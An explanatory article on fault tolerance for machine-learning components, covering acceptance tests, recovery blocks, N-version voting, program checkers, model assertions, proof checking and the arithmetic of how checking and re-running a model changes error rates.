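# Checking machine-learning outputs with ordinary code and re-running the model when a check fails

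## What does it mean to check a model's output and run it again?

Machine-learning models sometimes give wrong outputs, and their developers can seldom predict which inputs will cause the errors. One remedy is to leave the model unchanged and check every output with ordinary code, which engineers can test and in some cases prove correct. The code accepts or rejects each output, and the model runs again after a rejection. This idea belongs to fault tolerance, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping systems working when some part of them is faulty.

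In a hypothetical example, a light aircraft with a top speed of 100 metres per second carries a downward-facing camera, and a neural network estimates the aircraft's position from a new image every second. A short program, which contains no information about images or terrain, checks each estimate. It measures the distance from the last position it accepted and divides by the time elapsed. If the new estimate is 60 metres away after one second, the implied speed is 60 metres per second and the program accepts it. If the estimate is four kilometres away, the implied speed is 4,000 metres per second, so the program rejects it and the network runs again.

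In outline, with *n* as the largest number of tries:

```
repeat up to n times:
    output = model(input)
    if the checker accepts output:
        return output
    input = the same input again, or a changed one
return fallback
```

The *model* is the machine-learning component, here the network. The *checker*, also called an acceptance test, a monitor or a verifier, is the ordinary program that accepts or rejects the model's output. An *attempt* is one run of the model followed by one check of its output, and a *re-run* is another attempt after a rejection. If the checker rejects the output of every attempt, the system uses a *fallback*, such as the position from a conventional navigation program.

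A checker can accept a wrong estimate (a *false acceptance*) or reject a correct one (a *false rejection*). Suppose the aircraft flies north at 60 metres per second and the network places it 30 metres too far east. The implied speed is about 67 metres per second, which is plausible, so the checker accepts the wrong estimate. Now suppose that the last accepted estimate was 80 metres behind the aircraft. The next correct estimate implies a speed of 140 metres per second, so the checker rejects it. Running the network again on the same image would not help, because the rejected estimate was already correct.

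Three probabilities describe the loop. The *error rate per attempt*, ε, is the probability that one run of the model gives a wrong output. p_a is the probability that the checker accepts an output given that it is wrong, and p_r is the probability that it rejects an output given that it is right. Neither p_a nor p_r means much alone, since a checker that accepted everything would have a p_r of zero but catch no errors.

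### The proposal of 2019

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, surveyed ways to show that a learned component is safe enough for a critical system. They think it is usually unreasonable to expect such components to be as reliable as traditional hardware or software, so the surrounding system has to tolerate the occasional wrong output. To do this, the system must detect the wrong output and replace it with a suitable value so that processing can continue.

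Several of the detection methods listed in the survey check whether the inputs have drifted away from the training data, whether the sensors that feed the model are healthy, or whether the model's own measure of confidence is low. Another method uses a simple monitor to compare the output itself with reasonable values. If the monitor finds the output invalid, the model runs again, with the same input if the model is non-deterministic and with a different input otherwise. The survey is long but covers this proposal in a few sentences, and it gives no measurement of the benefit.

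Whether a second run can help depends largely on whether the input changes. A deterministic network that receives the same image does the same arithmetic and returns the same estimate, which the checker rejects again, so the second run wastes time. A non-deterministic model, such as a language model that picks its words partly at random, may return a different result from the same input. A deterministic model may also do so if a brief disturbance in the processor caused the original error. A *transient error* is one that may not recur when the same input runs again, and a *persistent error* is one that recurs every time. A model that samples its answers can still make persistent errors, for example by getting a particular question wrong on every sample.

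The loop has to change the input to handle persistent errors. *Re-expression* means changing the input in a way that should keep the right answer the same or move it by a known amount. Dimming the camera image slightly doesn't change the aircraft's true position. Cropping the image so that its centre moves ten metres east should move the estimate ten metres east, and the program can then subtract the ten metres.

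Detection and replacement can succeed or fail separately. If the checker catches a wrong position and every re-run repeats it, the system can still avoid steering by it. But a monitor has to protect the system while leaving the model enough freedom to be useful, which Ashmore and colleagues list among the open challenges. Lowering the speed limit in the example from 100 to 65 metres per second would catch the estimate that lay 30 metres too far east, but it would also reject correct estimates whenever the aircraft picked up a tailwind.

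### Recovery blocks

The scheme is much older than the models it is now used to check. *Tolerance of Design Faults*, by Powell, Arlat and colleagues, traces the idea of detecting errors with dissimilar computations back to nineteenth-century writing on Charles Babbage's mechanical computers. The loop descends directly from the recovery block, which Brian Randell and a group at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne devised in the 1970s. *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978), a reprint of a 1975 paper, aimed to deal with errors caused by mistakes left in the design, as well as occasional hardware malfunctions.

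That aim rules out the usual remedy for hardware, which is to replace a worn-out part with an identical spare that will normally work. Software does not wear out. Smith (1988) observes in *A Survey of Software Fault Tolerance Techniques* that its faults can only be mistakes of design and implementation, and that an exact copy of a program contains all of them. Hecht therefore asked, in *Fault-Tolerant Software for Real-Time Applications*, for backup programs that are deliberately different from the originals, and for error detection as independent as possible of the software it protects.

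*Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (Melliar-Smith, 1983), a report for NASA, describes the recovery block, which holds one acceptance test and a ranked list of *alternates*, different programs for the same job. The first alternate runs, and the acceptance test then returns true or false. A false result, a crash or a timeout counts as a failure. After a failure, the system restores every variable to the value it had on entry to the block, then starts the next alternate. If the last alternate fails, the block fails and recovery passes to the enclosing block.

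Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, class this as backward error recovery: the system returns to an earlier state instead of repairing the current one. Forward recovery, the alternative, requires designers to foresee how the system can fail. Backward recovery needs no diagnosis, which suits neural networks because often nobody can say why a network got a particular image wrong. But once a process has accepted a block's results, only an enclosing block can undo them, and in the aircraft, re-running the model cannot undo an action the autopilot has already taken based on an estimate.

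In Melliar-Smith's example, three programs for sorting a list of numbers are tried in turn until a result passes an acceptance test. The test checks that the result is in order and that its elements add up to the same sum as before. It deliberately doesn't check that the elements are the same, because that would take more computation, so a faulty program that turned 1, 4, 4 into 2, 3, 4 would pass. The test only has to establish that the result is acceptable for the program that requested it, and the designer decides how strict to be. Later in the same report, however, Melliar-Smith doubts that acceptability is a strict enough standard where reliability must be very high. He also notes that false acceptances are harder to trace than false rejections, which engineers can find afterwards from a log of rejections.

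Smith's example computes a square root by Newton's method, then by bisection if that fails. The test squares the result and compares it with the original number, which is far simpler than either method. But Smith's printed code tests the signed difference instead of its absolute value, so it accepts any result whose square is less than the original number, such as 3 for the square root of 100. A checker is also software, and Smith lists its exposure to design faults among the main weaknesses of the recovery block.

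Compared with a recovery block, the loop of 2019 keeps the acceptance test and gives up the alternates. This is a real loss. Smith points out that plain return to an earlier state has a major flaw when errors recur, because whatever caused the first failure may still be there; the system should go forward again by another method. A recovery block does exactly that. A re-run of a single model relies on chance, or on a changed input, for anything to turn out differently. (The *retry block*, a relative of the recovery block, re-runs one program on re-expressed inputs until an acceptance test passes or the attempts run out.)

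Hecht sketched recovery blocks for navigation and attitude control in 1976, and *Navigation Recovery Block Design Description* (Hitt and Prater, 1987) describes one for a flight navigation problem that uses VOR, a system of radio beacons. Melliar-Smith reports a suggestion from NASA staff that is even closer to present practice. Engineers would keep a simple, heavily validated flight-control program as a spare, together with an equally validated acceptance test, and install each improved but less proven version as the first alternate to run. If that first alternate is a neural network, the arrangement is a checked model with a conventional fallback.

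### Voting among separate programs

In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis introduced *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write several programs from one specification, all the programs run on the same input, and a vote decides the output. Avižienis considers the way the decision is made to be the most fundamental difference from recovery blocks. The vote is a generic procedure that checks for agreement, whereas an acceptance test has to be specific to each service. Three position networks, for example, could vote without anyone specifying a speed limit. But a majority vote fails whenever most of the versions are wrong on the same input, and Smith adds that voting is also a problem when there are several right answers or the versions round their results differently. The case for voting therefore depends on the versions failing independently, an assumption that John Knight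 and Nancy Leveson tested experimentally in the 1980s. Ashmore and colleagues suggest voting among several models to avoid the difficulty of defining a monitor, though they leave open how independent models can be if they learned from the same data.

### What is dissimilar, and what is not

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from an aviation, rail and car industry working group, defines a component as redundant if removing it would not change the system's function. A checker fits this definition because the system would still produce position estimates without it. It also provides *dissimilar redundancy*, which means that a second component is built differently from the first so that the two are less likely to fail together. The network learned from training images, while a programmer wrote the checker using a physical limit. Fog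 can spoil the network's estimate, but it does not affect how the checker divides distance by time.

A re-run uses the same model, with the same weights and training data, and therefore the same blind spots. Delseny and colleagues list what can make two learned components dissimilar: different training sets, kinds of model, software frameworks, sensors, or hardware. A re-run on the same image changes none of these. The dissimilarity between the checking code and the model therefore helps detect errors, but it does not directly help replace them with correct outputs.

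A single cause can make the checker and the model fail on the same case, which is called a *common-mode failure*. Suppose the camera mount slips and every later estimate is 30 metres too far east. The checker then compares one displaced estimate with another, finds an ordinary speed and accepts. It misses the error because its stored position came from the same camera, even though its code is entirely different from the network's.

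Engineers also distinguish *redundancy in space*, which adds components, from *redundancy in time*, which uses one component more than once. The flight-control computers of the Airbus A320, as Powell and colleagues describe them, use redundancy in space. Each computer has two lanes that run differently designed programs for the same function. One lane drives the control surfaces and the other monitors it. If their results diverge, the computer isolates its output and another computer takes over. Checking and re-running a model combines both kinds of redundancy, because it adds a small component, the checking code, and runs the much larger model again when a check fails.

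Powell and colleagues cite observations of one real system in which diverse software added between 42 and 71 per cent to the cost of development from functional specification to system test. Running an existing model again requires no second development, but it takes time while the system is operating. This delay is easy to bound because, as Ashmore and colleagues note, a typical neural network does about the same amount of computation whatever the input. If the position network needs 0.2 seconds for each image and a new image arrives every second, four attempts take 0.8 seconds and leave 0.2 seconds for the checker, while a fifth attempt would leave it no time.

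## How can ordinary code tell that an output is wrong?

Ordinary code can often check an answer that it could not easily have produced. For example, a program that looks for two smaller whole numbers whose product is 8,051 by trying the primes in order has to go as far as 83, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. With numbers of many hundreds of digits, the search becomes impractical on today's computers, but the multiplication is still almost instant.

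NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in a time that grows only as a power of the input's size. For the hardest of these problems, every known way of finding a solution can take exponentially long. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) treats this as one case of a much broader idea, keeping a hint that might be wrong but is easy to check. A model's output can serve as such a hint.

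Whether an output is easier to check than to produce depends on the property being checked. A program can check that a delivery route is under 500 kilometres by adding up the distances. Checking that it is the shortest possible route may be as hard as finding it, because the program has to rule out all the others.

### From format checks to formal proofs

Checks differ in how much of the right answer they pin down. The order below runs roughly from weak to strong.

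Suppose a language model reads a scanned invoice and returns the date, each charge and the total. A *format and range* check tests whether the date exists, the charges are numbers and the total is not negative. It rejects an impossible date such as 31 February, but it accepts a valid date that is wrong, such as 3 May when the invoice is dated 8 May.

An *invariant* is a relation that holds for every correct output. On an invoice without tax or discounts, the charges add up to the total. If the model returns charges of 40 and 26 and a total of 65, the check fails, but it doesn't show which of the three numbers is wrong. Two misreadings that cancel out will pass, as will an output that attaches each charge to the wrong item. Designers can often make an invariant stricter with little extra work. Melliar-Smith's sorting test, for example, used a plain sum. *Hints and Principles for Computer System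 Design* suggests putting each element through a hash function, which turns it into a scrambled number, and combining these numbers in a way that doesn't depend on their order. The lists 1, 4, 4 and 2, 3, 4, which have the same sum, would then almost certainly give different results.

Checks for *consistency over time* compare an output with its neighbours in a sequence, as the speed limit in the aircraft example does. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes one such monitor that translates clauses of the official highway code into logical assertions, and another for objects that move periodically, such as those on a production line. These checks catch sudden errors but miss errors that stay the same from one moment to the next.

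*Applying the inverse function* means working back from the answer to the question, such as by multiplying factors together or squaring a square root. It is a strong check where an inverse exists, but several answers may lead back to the same question. For example, 1 × 8,051 equals 8,051, so when checking a factorization, the code also needs a rule that both factors be greater than one. Delseny and colleagues warn that for systems using machine learning, engineers usually cannot compute an inverse and have difficulty expressing invariants.

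### A worked example: checking a plan

When the output is a plan, a checker can carry it out in simulation. In a hypothetical example, a hospital robot has to take a blood sample from a ward to a laboratory. The reception desk lies between the two. The laboratory is locked, its key is at the desk, and the robot's gripper holds one item at a time. A program called a plan validator stores these rules:

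| Action | Conditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Move to a room | The room is next to the robot's present one, and is not locked | The robot is in that room |
| Pick up an item | The item is in the same room, and the gripper is empty | The gripper holds the item |
| Put down an item | The gripper holds the item | The item is in the room, and the gripper is empty |
| Unlock the laboratory | The robot is at the desk, and the gripper holds the key | The laboratory is unlocked |

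A model proposes six steps: pick up the sample, move to the desk, pick up the key, unlock the laboratory, move to the laboratory, put down the sample. The validator starts from the initial state and checks each action's conditions in turn. If they hold, it updates the state.

| Step | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick up the sample | Sample in the ward: true. Gripper empty: true | The robot is in the ward, holding the sample |
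| 2. Move to the desk | Desk next to the ward: true. Not locked: true | The robot is at the desk, holding the sample |
| 3. Pick up the key | Key at the desk: true. Gripper empty: **false** | Rejected |

The plan fails at step 3. The validator doesn't check the later steps, because the rules define no state after an illegal action.

A working plan fetches the key first: move to the desk, pick up the key, unlock the laboratory, put down the key, return to the ward, pick up the sample, move to the desk, move to the laboratory, put down the sample. All nine actions are legal, and the validator then confirms that the sample is in the laboratory. It needs this last test because a plan can be legal without delivering the sample, such as one that consists only of "move to the desk".

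If five actions were possible at every step, a planner that tried every nine-step sequence would have to try about two million. The validator checks only the nine steps of the finished plan, whatever method produced it. But it only shows that the plan works under the stored rules. If blood samples spoil after ten minutes and the rules don't include this, a plan that takes half an hour still passes.

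### Tests and proofs

When the output is itself a program, a checker can *run tests* on it. Suppose a model writes a leap-year function that only checks whether the year is divisible by four. The function is right about 2023, 2024 and 2028 but wrong about 1900, which was not a leap year, so it will pass any test suite that lacks a year like 1900. *Communication Efficient Checking of Big Data Operations* (2017) notes that testing can never demonstrate the absence of bugs. A plan validator checks the exact plan the robot will follow, but a test suite checks a program on only a few inputs, so whether it works on the others has to be inferred.

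A *formal proof* covers all the inputs at once. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the user writes a statement in a precise formal language, and a person or a model supplies a proof. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that every step follows by the rules of the logic. If the kernel accepts, and the kernel itself has no bug, the statement follows from the axioms. It doesn't matter how the proof was found, so a model can propose a thousand broken proofs and the only loss is time. (Lean also allows an author to fill a gap with the word `sorry`, which produces a warning instead of an error, so an automatic checker has to look for it and reject it.)

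The de Bruijn criterion is the principle that a small independent program should be able to verify any proof a computer generates. *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) describes a proof that relied on a long computer search for the smallest sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put any list of a given length in order. The search program logged its successful steps, and a separate program used the log to check the result in just over six hours, without repeating the search. That second program could also have been wrong, so the goal of the 2015 work was to extract a new checker directly from a formal proof of the underlying theory. The log did not have to be trusted, because the new checker tests whatever it reads there.

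No proof checker can tell whether a formal statement says what its author meant. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a flight plan never burns more fuel than the aircraft carries, and writes this as "fuel loaded minus fuel burned is at least zero", using natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers include no negative values, and 2 minus 5 evaluates to 0. The statement is therefore true of every flight plan, including one that needs twice the fuel on board, and Lean would correctly accept a proof of it. Somebody has to compare the formal statement with the engineer's intention to find the mistake.

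### Checking a result instead of a program

Computer scientists developed a theory of checking single results well before neural networks became common. Its central work is *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995). A research grant abstract on Grantome, a database of grants, places the theory between the older approaches of verification, which is hard to do, and testing, which gives no mathematical guarantee.

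Their *program checker* receives a program P, an input x and the answer P(x). It treats P as a black box, so it knows nothing of how P works, but it may make random choices and ask P for its answers on other inputs. It has to meet two conditions:

1. If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts with high probability.
2. If P(x) is wrong, the checker rejects with high probability.

The second condition limits p_a, the probability of a false acceptance, for every possible program and every wrong answer. That is much stronger than a rate measured on a sample of errors. The first condition is less helpful for machine learning because it limits false rejections only for a program that never makes a mistake, and learned models make mistakes. If P(x) is right but P is wrong on some other input, the conditions allow the checker to either accept or reject P(x).

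A checker can expose a program's errors by comparing its outputs with each other. Suppose a program P should multiply by 7 but returns 74 for 7 × 12. The checker splits 12 at random into, say, 5 and 7, and runs P on each. P returns 35 and 49, which add up to 84, not 74, so the checker rejects the answer.

*A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers with an Elementary Proof* (2014) shows why this works. A first stage tests whether P is wrong on more than an eighth of all inputs, and if so rejects it with a probability of at least 3/4. If P is wrong on no more than an eighth, it has at most a 1/8 chance of getting each of the two random parts wrong. Both products are then right with a probability of at least 3/4, and when they are, their sum differs from the wrong answer. Ten independent repetitions reduce the chance of missing the error to at most one in a million.

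Another standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. According to a grant abstract on Grantome, a "yes" is easy to check when the program also supplies the relabelling. A "no" comes with nothing to check, so the checker picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles its labels and runs the program to test whether the result is isomorphic to the first graph. If the two graphs are not isomorphic, a correct program answers "yes" exactly when the first graph was picked. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph doesn't reveal which one was picked, so the program's answer matches the pick only half the time. A false "no" has about one chance in a million of passing 20 rounds.

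All these extra questions take time. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) notes that a checker of this kind may take longer than the original computation. Some checks avoid this problem because they make no further calls. Freivalds's method of 1979 tests a claimed product C of two matrices A and B by picking a random vector y of zeros and ones and comparing Cy with A(By). According to *proof of work certificates for high complexity*, a set of lecture slides, a wrong product fails each such test with a probability of at least one half. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, ordinary matrix multiplication needs a billion multiplications of single numbers, while one test needs about three million. Checksums that guard the arithmetic inside a neural network use similar identities.

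Checkers are attractive for machine learning because nobody has to understand the program being checked. *Communication Efficient Checking of Big Data Operations* points out that a checker can make the results of a fast algorithm certain even when the algorithm is too complicated for the programmer to understand fully. It adds that a checker can never detect errors that entered the input data before the algorithm ran. If the camera delivers a corrupted image, a checksum can confirm only that the network processed that image correctly.

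A more basic obstacle is that a photograph of a street can't be split into two random photographs whose labels determine the label of the original. The multiplication checker depends on this kind of split. It can split 12 into 5 and 7 because 7 × 12 equals 7 × 5 plus 7 × 7.

### How well do programmers write checks?

The theory assumes a correct checker, but short programs can be wrong too. LEDA, a library of algorithms, includes checkers that users can run after each computation. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) reports that one member of the research group used to say such checkers were simple enough for people to assume they were correct. When the group tried to prove it, they found a mistake in the checker for matchings. A matching is a set of a graph's edges in which no two edges share an endpoint. The checker never tested whether the pairs it received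 were edges of the graph, so it could accept pairs of points that no edge connected.

*The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (1990), by Nancy Leveson, Stephen Cha, John Knight and Timothy Shimeall, reports an experiment that compared the errors detected by checks inside a program with those detected by voting among separate versions. The researchers hired 24 graduate students at two American universities as programmers. Working alone, each student first wrote checks from the requirements of an aerospace application, without seeing any code, and then added checks to an existing program for that application.

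The students differed greatly in their ability to write effective checks. Some checks that could have caught an error missed it because they were in the wrong place in the program, and many others reported errors that did not exist. Yet the checks also found faults that a vote among 28 versions of the program had missed over a million random inputs. The researchers attributed this to the checks' access to the program's internal state, since a vote compares only final results.

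Checks written from the requirements alone did less well than requirements-based and code-based checks together. Code-based checks are mostly unavailable for neural networks. A programmer can read a navigation program and see that a certain variable should never be negative, but the millions of numbers inside a network seldom have a meaning that would support such a rule. The person who writes a network's checker therefore has to rely largely on the requirements.

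### Assertions over model outputs

Kang, Raghavan and colleagues tried the requirements-based approach on real models in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020). A *model assertion* is an ordinary function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score for how likely or severe an error is. For example, they had noticed that a network trained on still images made cars "flicker" in video. It would detect a car in one frame, miss it in the next and detect it again in the third, although real cars don't disappear and reappear like this.

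They wrote six assertions for four tasks. Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code, including shared helper functions. For each assertion, they checked 50 random flagged cases by hand. The precision in the table is the share of those cases in which the model's output was wrong.

| Assertion | Condition that triggers it | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| News | A face in one scene of TV news changes identity, gender or hair colour | 100% |
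| ECG | A heart-rhythm classification switches to another class and back within 30 seconds | 100% |
| Multibox | Three detected vehicles overlap heavily | 100% |
| Agree | Camera and lidar (laser ranging) detections do not match | 98% |
| Flicker | An object vanishes and quickly reappears | 96% |
| Appear | An object is present only briefly | 88% |

The "flicker" and "appear" checks had imperfect scores because they raised false alarms on correct detections, 2 out of 50 and 6 out of 50 respectively. Both checks rely on code that decides which boxes in successive frames belong to the same car. When Kang and colleagues also counted mistakes in that code as errors, both scores rose to 100 per cent, so the false alarms came from that code.

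The model was highly confident in some of the errors. In the video task, the assertions found wrong boxes with higher confidence than about 94 per cent of all boxes. A monitor that flags only low-confidence outputs would have missed them.

When a check has high precision, its alarms are usually justified, but it can still miss most errors. The paper reports the share of errors caught only for a side experiment on human labels. A labelling company marked vehicles in 1,000 video frames and returned 469 boxes, 32 of which had the wrong class. An assertion that an object should keep the same label across frames caught 4 of the 32. This assertion can trigger only when the labels for an object disagree, so it misses a truck that is labelled a car in every frame. The share caught may be different for model outputs.

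An assertion's usefulness also depends on the data. The "flicker" assertion was useless on a driving dataset with only two frames a second, because too much can change in half a second. When the camera and the lidar disagree, the assertion shows that at least one is wrong, but not which.

*Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) describes Fixy, a system for finding errors that hand-written rules miss. Fixy learns the usual sizes and speeds of vehicles and pedestrians from existing labelled data, then ranks detections by how implausible they look. The researchers tested it on five driving scenes after removing every error that the hand-written rules "flicker", "appear" and "multibox" had found. Of Fixy's ten top-ranked remaining detections, 82 per cent were real errors, against 42 per cent for detections picked because they were near a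 confidence threshold. In many of the errors, the model had tracked an object without a gap and for long enough to satisfy the hand-written rules, but the object's boxes changed in unlikely ways.

Fixy also did well at finding objects that human labellers had missed. In one 15-second scene that the researchers audited exhaustively, it found 18 of 24. That rate is higher than 4 out of 32, but the tasks differ and the figure comes from a single scene. Fixy also has an easier job than a checker in a retry loop, because it produces a ranked list for people to review later, while a checker has to accept or reject each output as it arrives.

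Missed objects are especially hard to catch in a running system. *TRIM* (2026), which proposes a monitor for lidar detectors, observes that when a detector overlooks an object, there may be no candidate detection to examine. A time-based rule can flag a car that disappears for a frame, but not one the detector never found. A second sensor might find that car, but *TRIM* notes that adding sensors only for monitoring is not always worth the cost in production vehicles.

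### Why an image label has no specification

All the assertions above test properties related to correctness, such as steadiness, size or agreement. None tests whether the object in the picture is a pedestrian, which would require a definition of a pedestrian that code could apply to an image.

Delseny and colleagues try to define a pedestrian. A dictionary defines one as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" fixes that, but the dictionary then defines a person as a "human", and each further definition only leads to more words. They point out that any definition outside mathematics has this weakness. It is worse here because the gap between the concept of a human and the data, a grid of pixels, is so large. They therefore treat the training data as part of the specification, so that the examples partly define what a pedestrian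 is. Ordinary code could apply such a definition only by learning from the examples, which would make it a second model.

So for perception, and for many decisions that rest on it, the checker has to use a stand-in for correctness, and somebody has to choose how strict to make it. Ashmore and colleagues think that a monitor can protect safety, and that the hard part is leaving the model enough freedom.

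A hypothetical car on a motorway illustrates the difficulty. A neural network controls its speed, and a monitor rejects any command that would bring it too close to the vehicle in front. Both vehicles are travelling at 30 metres per second. The car takes half a second to react, during which it covers 15 metres, and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, which takes another 75 metres. The smallest safe gap depends on what the vehicle in front might do:

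| Assumption about the vehicle in front | Smallest gap the monitor allows |
|---|---|
| It could stop instantly | 90 metres |
| It could brake at 8 metres per second squared | 34 metres |
| It brakes no harder than the car behind | 15 metres |

Requiring a 90-metre gap protects against almost everything, but in heavy traffic other drivers would keep moving into the gap, and the monitor would repeatedly overrule the network. With a 15-metre minimum, the network could drive much as people do, but it could also follow at 20 metres and hit a vehicle that braked at 8 metres per second squared.

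Changing a monitor's threshold trades precision, the share of its detections that are correct, against recall, the share of real events that it detects. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) tests monitors that check sequences of events using a network's numerical summaries of what it perceives. In a controlled environment, where the researchers could compare every verdict with the truth, the monitors were mostly accurate, but adjusting their thresholds still clearly traded one measure against the other.

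The dilemma is much milder where a full specification exists. Lean's kernel accepts any valid proof, and the plan validator accepts any legal plan that delivers the sample, however strange. Both can reject the model's mistakes without restricting its methods. The motorway monitor has to restrict them because it can't predict how hard the driver in front will brake.

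## How much can checking and re-running reduce errors?

Suppose that a language model reads 1,000 scanned invoices and gets 100 of them wrong, so ε = 0.10. The checker accepts a wrong reading with probability p_a = 0.20 and rejects a right one with probability p_r = 0.05. All three numbers are hypothetical. On average, the first attempt at each invoice gives these results:

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
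|---|---|---|
| Right reading | 855 | 45 |
| Wrong reading | 20 | 80 |

The system delivers the 875 accepted readings, 20 of which are wrong. Before any re-runs, the error rate is therefore 2.3 per cent, compared with 10 per cent without a checker. The other 125 invoices go back to the model, although it had already read 45 of them correctly.

### The formula for independent attempts

An attempt produces a right output that the checker accepts with probability a, and a wrong output that the checker accepts with probability b:

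```
a = (1 − ε) × (1 − p_r) = 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855
b = ε × p_a             = 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.020
```

Assume for now that a and b are the same for every invoice and every attempt, whatever happened on earlier attempts, and that the number of attempts has no limit. The loop reaches attempt number j only if the checker rejected the first j − 1 outputs, which has probability (1 − a − b)^(j − 1). It then delivers a wrong output with probability b. Adding up the product of these two probabilities over every j gives the first result below, and the average number of attempts follows in the same way:

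```
probability that the delivered output is wrong = b / (a + b) = 2.3%
average number of attempts                     = 1 / (a + b) = 1.14
```

The error rate among accepted answers is the same as after a single attempt, because the odds that an accepted answer is right are the same on every attempt. Further attempts only increase the share of inputs that get an answer, which for the invoices is 87.5 per cent after one attempt, 98.4 per cent after two and 99.8 per cent after three. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calls a/(a + b) the precision ceiling, because the share of inputs that end with a right answer approaches this value and never exceeds it. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses Bayes' theorem to show that the accuracy of accepted answers does not depend on the number of samples when the checker never rejects a right answer.

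Whether re-running is worthwhile therefore depends on what would otherwise happen to the rejected invoices. If a clerk who never makes mistakes reads all 125 of them, 20 wrong readings remain. Unlimited re-runs would spare the clerk this work but raise the number of wrong readings to about 23.

Some systems have no fallback and deliver the last output even if the checker rejected it. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this arrangement too. With one attempt, 10 per cent of the delivered readings are wrong, since the checker's verdict has no effect. With two attempts the figure is 3.25 per cent, and with three it is 2.4 per cent. Re-running improves accuracy here because it replaces rejected outputs that the system would otherwise have delivered.

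It is often easier to work with odds, the ratio of wrong answers to right ones:

```
odds after checking = ε / (1 − ε)  ×  p_a / (1 − p_r)
```

The invoice checker multiplies the odds that a reading is wrong by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, whatever model it checks. If a model were wrong half the time, 17 per cent of the readings this checker accepted would be wrong. If p_a equals 1 − p_r, the checker accepts right and wrong outputs equally often, so it doesn't change the error rate. Real checkers can be much weaker than the one in the example. The checker in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) rejected 83 of 137 wrong runs of a language-model agent on retail tasks, and 16 of 92 right ones. This roughly halved the odds that a run was wrong, but 54 of the 130 accepted runs were still wrong.

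Engineers have long used the same formula for data links, which resend a packet when its checksum fails. Wang and Luo (2018), in *Correct Undetected Errors with List Decoding in ARQ Error-control Systems*, write the error rate as the probability of an undetected error divided by the sum of that probability and the probability of correct receipt. A k-bit checksum misses a corrupted packet with a probability of about one in 2^k, so each added bit halves p_a, but nobody knows an equally simple way to halve an invoice checker's false acceptances. For data links, *Coding Versus ARQ in Fading Channels* (2009) concludes that a designer who faces a strict limit on undetected errors should lengthen the checksum and leave the transmission rate almost unchanged.

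### Inputs of unequal difficulty

In the formula, every invoice is equally likely to be misread. Suppose instead that 900 of the invoices are clear and 100 are faded, and that the model misreads 1 per cent of the clear ones and 91 per cent of the faded ones. The average error rate is still 10 per cent and the checker's p_a and p_r are unchanged, so the first attempt gives the same four numbers as in the first table: 855, 45, 20 and 80.

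The re-runs are much less accurate. For a faded invoice, a is 0.09 × 0.95 = 0.0855 and b is 0.91 × 0.20 = 0.182, so the reading that the checker eventually accepts has a 68 per cent chance of being wrong. With unlimited attempts, about 68 faded invoices and 2 clear ones end up wrong. That is 7.0 per cent of all readings delivered, three times the error rate of the readings accepted on the first attempt.

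Each round of rejections removes most of the clear invoices and leaves most of the faded ones:

| Attempt | Invoices that reach it | Share that are faded | Readings accepted | Share of those that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 875 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 125 | 59% | 68 | 20% |
| 3 | 57 | 95% | 17 | 57% |

By the third attempt, a reading that passes the check is more likely to be wrong than right. If the system stops after two attempts and sends the rest to a clerk, 3.5 per cent of the readings it delivers without the clerk are wrong. The calculation may overstate the benefit of re-running, since it keeps p_a at 0.20 for the faded invoices, and wrong answers to hard inputs may be more likely to pass a check.

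*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) uses a model with the same structure, with easy tasks, hard tasks and an imperfect checker. In practice, tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Iyengar looked at Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. On average, it solves a problem 27 per cent of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would include at least one right answer for 96 per cent of the problems. The solve rates measured for each problem give only 61 per cent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. In 1983 Melliar-Smith named the unjustified assumption that attempts fail independently as the primary concern with recovery blocks, even though those attempts came from different programs rather than from re-running the same one.

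### Errors that never change

In the extreme case, the model misreads the same 100 invoices in the same way every time, and the checker is deterministic. Re-running then changes nothing. The system reads 85.5 per cent of the invoices correctly and 2 per cent wrongly, and never answers the remaining 12.5 per cent. Without a limit on attempts, the loop would run forever on those invoices.

A faulty checker can cause repeated rejections, as can a model that keeps making errors. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested checking programs that language models had written for agent tasks. Between 88 and 96 per cent of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every test case for their task, whether the answer was correct or not. Re-running the model would not produce an answer that such a program accepts.

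A checker that makes random choices will eventually accept a mistake that the model keeps repeating. Suppose the checker accepts a wrong reading with probability 0.20 each time, independently of its earlier verdicts. With unlimited attempts, all 100 wrong readings pass and the error rate returns to 10 per cent, as if there were no checker. The loop needs either a limit on attempts or a record of outputs the checker has already rejected.

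| Per 1,000 invoices | Right | Wrong | No answer | Second attempts that the checker accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, under any of the assumptions | 855 | 20 | 125 | |
| Unlimited attempts, equally hard invoices | 977 | 23 | 0 | 88% |
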